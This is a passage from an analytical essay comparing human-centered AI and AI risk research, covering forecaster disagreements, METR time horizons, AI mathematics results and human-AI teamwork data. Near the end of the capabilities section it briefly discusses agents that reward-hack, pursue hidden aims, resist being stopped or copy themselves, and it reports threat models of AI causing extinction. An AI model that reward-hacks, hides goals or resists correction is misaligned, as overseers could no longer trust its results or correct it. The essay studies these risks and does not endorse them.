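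A safer calculation uses upper and lower limits. At least half of the skeptics put the chance of powerful AI at 90% or more, and no skeptic's final forecast for catastrophe was above 2%. For at least half of them, the risk of catastrophe if powerful AI is developed was therefore at most 2% ÷ 0.90, or 2.2%. At least half of the concerned group put the overall risk at 20% or more, so their risk if powerful AI is developed was at least that high. Different expectations about whether AI will match or beat people at most cognitive work therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

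But the groups' expectations differed widely for a more extreme kind of AI. Participants estimated when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

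Whether capability forecasts explain the disagreement depends on what "capability" means. The groups agreed in their forecasts of AI matching people, but they may have been centuries apart on when it would far surpass them. Rosenberg and colleagues name this gap as one of the main sources of disagreement.

But the displacement question is about power, which depends on more than AI's ability. Someone who expects governments to keep highly capable AI under control would give a late date, and someone who expects companies to hand decisions to AI soon would give an early one. The Forecasting Research Institute lists when skeptics expect superintelligence as a question for further research. Until someone asks them, nobody can say how much of the 405-year difference comes from expectations about the technology.

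The skeptics' reasons for their late date concerned both capability and use. They thought a long tail of tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots might lag behind software. The median skeptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Skeptics also thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would stay more like a tool than an agent and affect the world much as the internet has. This is close to Shneiderman's picture of the future, but these skeptics also forecast AI that outperforms people in nearly every field.

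### Goals, institutions and long arguments

The groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction. The median concerned participant put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 12%, and the median skeptic at 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference.

Part of the reason is that the two groups disagreed about goals. The skeptics accepted that an AI might develop dangerous goals but saw no reason to think these more likely than harmless ones. They argued that an advanced system might be indifferent to people, and that deception and violence have drawbacks that could make them poor strategies. The concerned group replied that instrumental convergence would make even an indifferent system dangerous. They also expected that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited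 goal, and that more restricted systems might be unable to stop it.

The skeptics also thought that killing every human is extremely hard. As a result, the gap narrows sharply for less extreme outcomes.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 170 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
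| Any of several bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

The "several bad outcomes" include extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The groups nearly agree about these outcomes over a thousand years, so a large part of their disagreement is about when AI will go wrong and how badly. The last row is closest to human-centered AI's concern with how people use technology, and the skeptics were more worried about it. However, the survey treated its outcomes as mutually exclusive, so people who expected extinction had less probability left to assign to a decline in well-being.

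Expectations about institutions also mattered. Skeptics tended to think that society would notice early harm and respond, that guardrails would be good, though imperfect, and that alignment research would make progress. The concerned group expected commercial and political competition to make developers careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to broader outlooks. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

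The concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments may not extend beyond AI, as readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with history have to offer a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the past. Skeptics also objected that extinction requires a long chain of failures, and the concerned group objected that survival requires a long chain of successes.

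People who estimate different probabilities do not always recommend different policies. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If many skeptics agree, even a 170-fold difference in estimated risk might not explain why two fields choose different work.

### Cruxes that may already have resolved

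Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but the one about novel math problems has probably come true already, since AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026. The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had. Judging by their earlier answers, participants should barely change their forecasts. The median skeptic would move from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from about 24% to 20%.

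On another question, about AI's skill at forecasting, the concerned group gave a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best systems on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the combined forecast of its users in May 2026 but remained well behind its professionals. If AI has since caught up, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe should double to 0.20%.

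The METR question matters much more. The laboratory results in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 did not meet the question's conditions, because models could not yet reliably rent the computers they would need.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2023 skeptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

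Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about scores on three tests for language models and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. In 2022, superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030.

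The superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, also expected slower progress, as the claim predicts, and their forecasts of progress were less accurate. This doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Individuals' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-run risk.

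That missing correlation is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because the accuracy scores cover topics from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and a person could score well overall after badly misjudging AI. It would be better to compare views on AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone, but there are only four of these, three of them about similar tests, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Better still would be to ask the superforecasters for new estimates of the risk, now that AI has advanced faster than they expected.

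### Expert timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor.

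The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so an expert who gave the median answers would reach a 50% chance of AGI only in the late 2050s.

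The wording makes these dates hard to interpret. Panelists were predicting what other panelists would say, and the others might be slow to agree that AGI had arrived or might say so too soon. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it presented answers to a similar question. A footnote to the 2026 report also gives a different definition, which requires AI to beat the top human performance at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

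The main definition is also strict. A system that transformed science but failed in one office job would not count, nor would one that a company kept for its own use. So the 2050 date is a poor guide to when AI might be able to escape human control.

Panelists' expectations are rising, and the superforecasters' are rising fastest. The survey asked twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a 10-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI was still progressing faster than some of the forecasts. In April, both groups expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human about three and a half hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured a model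 at three hours and six minutes.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group shortened its timelines slightly more in a mid-2026 post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Superforecasters on the panel now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. They also expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. If the superforecasters still think extinction is much less likely than AI experts do, expecting AGI later can no longer be the reason. To find out whether they still think so, the institute would have to ask the same panelists how likely they think a catastrophe is.

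## Measured AI capabilities since 2022 and what each side assumed

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the two fields may have misjudged it too. Some measurements are now relevant to each of the five assumptions in a capability trajectory (generality, independence, level, timing and settings of use). However, most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

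### Generality

For most of AI's history, each successful system did one job, such as playing chess or translating text. Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, yet they can translate, summarize, write programs and answer legal questions without separate training for each task. ChatGPT gave the public easy access to such a model in November 2022.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic disciplines, give some idea of how much these broad systems have improved. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though that model could use tools, which may explain part of the rise. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*,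 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the test's makers.

Unlike an exam, a game tests how a system acts as well as what it knows. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI.

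If Shneiderman was right in 2021 that learning algorithms fail in novel situations, models should do much worse at the game's 2026 sequel than at the original. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top human players win about 95%. The original's hardest setting is tougher, and there Astra won 17% while top players win an estimated 85%. Astra trails the best players even at the game it has read a great deal about, so unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main reason for the gap.

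Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors.

### Independence and METR's time horizons

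The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the best-known measure of how much an AI system can do without help. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed paid professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

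The curve is logistic. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), it can be written as:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or 50%. Suppose k is 1 and the horizon is 4 hours. The agent has odds of 2 (67%) on two-hour tasks and 4 (80%) on one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon is 240 minutes ÷ 99, or about 2.4 minutes. An agent with a long time horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

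The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

A METR researcher discussed the Claude Opus 4.5 figure below in an AXRP interview, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The latest figure is from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

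| METR's measurement | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about five doublings, or one every four months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase each year. The average since 2019 that Bengio and colleagues cited, seven months, would mean roughly a threefold increase. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the latest models as finishing a working week's tasks, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

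The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied how METR's analysis treats the time people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

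The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, it warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The newer tasks are longer, but Faisal reports that most of the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

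Another criticism is that doublings of the time horizon don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

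The horizon's omissions matter more for the two fields. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it timed had no more background than a new employee would. So the horizon measures how much an agent can do after someone has defined the job. A user also can't judge from a task's length whether to trust the agent with it. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

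### Level: three results in mathematics

Human-centered design usually assumes that people stay skilled enough to check AI's work. Mathematics is now the clearest challenge to that assumption. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half was still open in late November.

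Physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed the computer-checked version of its Yang-Mills proof. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written version ran to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI had not yet released it. In November, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The system had the proof by the third day, according to Linford (2026) in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

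The third result is a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Anthropic's AI. It took 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was spelling out every step precisely enough for a program to verify.

These results support risk researchers' expectation that AI would produce work its supervisors could not easily have done. But they complicate the argument that a supervisor who cannot follow the work cannot meaningfully approve it. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians can accept a proof that none of them has read if they have read the statement it proves and trust the checker. Few of the jobs people give to agents can be checked this way; no program can verify, for example, that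 a shop has chosen the right packaging supplier.

### Work that no program can score

Automatic checking also helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works best when a computer can score each attempt. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress, mainly in these two subjects. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

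*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model in August matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is too small to rule out a modest improvement, and its human score suggests that people often disagree with the labels too. Still, models that can solve long-standing mathematical problems apparently cannot reliably judge which of two research ideas is better.

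METR found the same weakness with different tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to use, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, Faisal reports that METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." METR has too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them. The two fields could still reasonably differ in what they expect of future capabilities, because it isn't yet known whether gains in checkable work will spread to work that requires judgment.

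If AI's gains on tasks that programs can score do not spread to tasks that require judgment, AI could speed up the building of more powerful systems more than it speeds up research on making them safe. Programs can score much of the engineering, but deciding which safety ideas deserve attention takes the kind of judgment that TASTE measures.

### From benchmarks to workplaces

Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work. Its researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt with no help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best were good at coding and data analysis but weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A later round included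 the two top models on Epoch's overall capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that they also fell short of the employee standard.

Eleven tasks at one institute are a narrow sample. The AI companies have far more data, and OpenAI published some of it on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, with no human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. The 46% success rate suggests that the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

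The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) found a larger gap at the 80% level in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Faisal puts the figures from inside the companies at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam estimates that the same models would reach about nine and six hours on METR's tasks, or 33 and 41 times as long. He inferred those estimates from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so they are not METR's measurements.

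Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file it needs. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the formula above, with k equal to 1, its 80% horizon would be only a quarter as long as if every task were possible. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% however short the tasks were. The exact ratios therefore mean little, but the two companies' data and Epoch's trial all suggest that agents perform worse on real work than on benchmarks.

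The gap also bears on whether designers can know in advance where a system will be used. As risk researchers expected, people now use a single model in thousands of settings that its developers never studied. But a model's scores on general tests don't show how well it will work in a particular office. Someone still has to study that office, its files and its standards, and human-centered researchers have the methods for this.

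### Timing: is AI speeding up AI research?

METR examined internal data at Anthropic for several months and published its conclusions on November 5, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

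Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

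Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, calculated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. For overall progress to double, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research on software in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, then:

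research output = √(labor × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling the output takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. She acknowledges that this is uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

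AI progress has sped up, but it may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that runaway acceleration will follow. A shortage of computing power for experiments has not prevented the current speed-up, but it could still limit a larger one.

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar stage. It announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

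### Which expectations have held

The table compares what writers in each field tended to expect with the measurements. Individual researchers in both fields held other views.

| Assumption | Human-centered AI | AI risk research | Measurements by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Systems fitted to a known task | Systems that handle most tasks | Favor risk research |
| Independence | People choose the steps | Agents choose the steps | Favor risk research for well-defined jobs |
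| Level | People remain the better judges | AI passes the best people at nearly everything | Divided: AI excels at some mathematics and trails on judgment |
| Timing | Human-like AI may be a century or more away | Estimates vary, many within decades | Much faster than a century would suggest, with no date settled |
| Settings of use | Designers can study them beforehand | Developers cannot foresee them all | Support both |

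Human-centered AI was most clearly wrong about how independently AI systems would work. Shneiderman expected supertools in which people keep choosing the steps, but agents now choose their own steps in tasks that would take a person many hours. His remark that emulating people might take 100 or 1,000 years also looks badly wrong, even though no system yet matches people at everything.

Xu's expectation that people will have to stay involved has held up better. People still decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough, and even the leading AI companies say this of their own research. But a research program that depends on AI's poor judgment could become outdated if models improve at judgment as they did at coding. Shneiderman's broader case for human control is less vulnerable to such progress because it also appeals to responsibility, which people can insist on keeping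 however good the machines become.

Risk researchers were right that developers would build general systems and then turn them into agents, but the tool view fit the products better for the first few years after 2022. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were very general, but they mostly answered requests and took few actions on their own. This made them closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the goal-driven systems in Omohundro's argument. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would stay a tool was extrapolating from these chatbots. Agents became widespread only in 2025 and 2026, when companies gave similar models software that let them act repeatedly.

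The risk literature also gave readers little reason to expect AI's abilities to be so uneven. It described an abstract superintelligence that beats people at nearly everything, whereas today's models can prove theorems and still fail at routine office work. Because of this unevenness, people can judge the same forecast in opposite ways. Mowshowitz considers progress several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, while Naam calculates that the scenario overstates what AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at how fast one company's models improve, and Naam at how long a job two other companies' models can complete reliably.

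In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found it reassuring that agents could work alone only briefly. That limit has clearly weakened. The highest time horizon in METR's November update is more than five times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The other limits they described need separate tests.

### What capability tests leave open

A time horizon records whether an agent finished a job. It doesn't show what the agent would do with more access or whether it would resist being stopped. Two agents could earn identical scores even if one had no aim beyond the task and the other had a hidden aim that finishing the task happened to serve. Capability tests cannot distinguish these agents, but they can show limits on the damage the second could do, because an agent that lacks the ability to copy itself to another computer will fail to do so whatever its aim.

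Before METR publishes a time horizon, its reviewers look for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Such runs show that an agent's behavior can depart from what its designers wanted, but not that the agent has a lasting goal of its own, since training could also have produced a habit of taking shortcuts whenever a score is available. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to see how the agent behaves when the shortcut is gone, or when it has something to gain from avoiding correction.

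Capability scores also cannot settle whether a computer is just a tool, as Shneiderman believes, whether companies will give agents wide permissions, or whether governments will react to early accidents. Capability measurements mainly bear on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, so someone could accept every measurement here and still consider unintended power-seeking anywhere from very unlikely to very likely.

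## People and AI agents at work: experiments, workplace data and incidents

Capability tests usually measure an AI system working alone, so they leave out how people work with it. Experiments can show whether results improve when a person stays involved, as human-centered AI recommends, and workplace data provide some evidence of whether people who use agents actually supervise them.

### When a person and an AI do better together

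Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. An AI can improve a person's work without meeting this standard. If a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right alone and 80% with an AI's help, but the AI alone gets 85%, the pair still does worse than the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The average effect was a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of what the better party achieves alone.

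Combining people with AI brought gains when people outperformed the AI to begin with, and losses when the AI outperformed them. Combinations also tended to bring losses on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on creating content.

An example shows how a competent person can make a better system worse. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who would be right in 700 cases alone reviews every answer. The doctor corrects half of the AI's 100 mistakes but also overturns 10% of its 900 correct answers:

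900 − 90 + 50 = 860

The doctor does far better with the AI than without it, but the patients would have done better still if the doctor had never overruled it. The table shows how the results would change if the same doctor reviewed weaker and stronger systems, still correcting half of their mistakes and overturning a tenth of their correct answers.

| AI alone | AI with the doctor's review | Change |
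|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| 99% | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

Review helps only if the doctor is more than a ÷ (1 − a) times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, where a is the AI's accuracy. That threshold is 1.5 for an AI that is right 60% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. This doctor's ratio is 5, so the review stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes 83%.

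Real doctors would probably learn to overrule a very accurate system less often, which would reduce the losses. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. When the AI is 90% accurate, the doctor introduces 90 mistakes and corrects 50, so the review still reduces total harm if the corrected mistakes are, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the new ones. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor whose only job is to catch the AI's fatal errors.

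### Newer comparisons

The experiments behind the 2024 average predate today's agents, and some later evidence is about speed rather than accuracy. In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. According to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. Developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, because better tools don't automatically make people better at noticing how much the tools help.

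In medicine, King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while a panel of 21 American and British doctors solved 19.9%. However, the doctors were generalists, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI.

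The study also did not test the doctors and the AI together, so it cannot show what a doctor using the system would achieve. Suppose the AI is right in 85% of cases and a doctor in 20%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of the two would then be right in 88% of cases:

1 − 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.88

A team could reach 88% only if it always recognized which of two conflicting diagnoses was correct. If it always trusted the doctor, it would be right 20% of the time. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in earlier experiments suggests that a doctor who reviewed every answer might lower the AI's score, but only an experiment could show whether that would happen.

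This evidence partly supports the claim that the two fields disagree because they expect different capabilities from AI. The advice to have a person check each decision works best while people judge better than AI, so someone who expects AI to overtake doctors has good reason to doubt that advice.

### Why accuracy does not settle who is responsible

If an AI is wrong for 15 patients in every 100, somebody has to decide whether to use it, explain its mistakes, pay compensation and prevent further mistakes. A hospital or a manufacturer can do these things, but software cannot lose a medical license or pay damages, however accurate it becomes.

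Medical decisions also depend on what the patient wants, which better diagnosis cannot determine. Two patients with the same cancer and the same odds may prefer different treatments because one wants to live as long as possible and the other cares more about avoiding side effects.

Neither argument requires a doctor to approve every answer. In the example above, that rule would mean 40 fewer correct diagnoses in every 1,000 and would be hard to defend to the patients who were harmed. Shneiderman accepts that nobody can supervise an airbag while it inflates, but the people who design, test and install airbags are still responsible for them. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI make routine diagnoses while its managers remain accountable for choosing the system, tracking its errors and withdrawing it if the errors increase.

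Holding an individual doctor responsible is harder to justify when the doctor cannot judge the AI's work. Having the doctor sign the diagnosis then protects the manufacturer more than the patient. Human-centered researchers who want meaningful responsibility therefore need to assign it to people with the authority and information to change how the system works. Such people would still be needed if AI improved, though they would be different people.

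### More code than people can review

Programming offers the best data on what happens to supervision when AI produces work faster. A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a "pull request", a proposed change that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. This review was a well-established form of human control before AI agents existed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, though AI adoption explained only part of the increase. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The company's spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, even without counting one of the main tools.

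The stable share of reversals is encouraging, but developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. After the order to double output, each pull request received roughly 40% more review comments, while average review time hardly changed. Twice as many pull requests would therefore take about twice as much review time in total. The company could keep up by giving reviewers more time. It could also have AI do some of the reviewing, but people would then understand less of the program they are responsible for.

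*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity, measured in saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, projects increased by 50% and software releases by only 30%. The number of new apps rose moderately in four large app marketplaces, but overall app use did not rise.

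Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value this far below 1 means that they mostly need each other. A standard production formula with that elasticity, in which both kinds of effort initially count equally, is:

output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)

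A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels. If human effort stays the same, raising AI effort to 2.8 times its starting level increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort doubles, output grows by 127%. The equal weighting is illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in coding could produce only a small increase in finished software.

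This fits Xu's expectation that people will have to stay involved. But a company that finds its reviewers are slowing everything down has a reason to remove them, as Branwen's argument about tools and agents implies. Whether companies remove them will depend partly on how good AI becomes at the remaining steps and partly on how much risk the companies accept.

There are early signs that AI-written code gets less review in AI development itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with them was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

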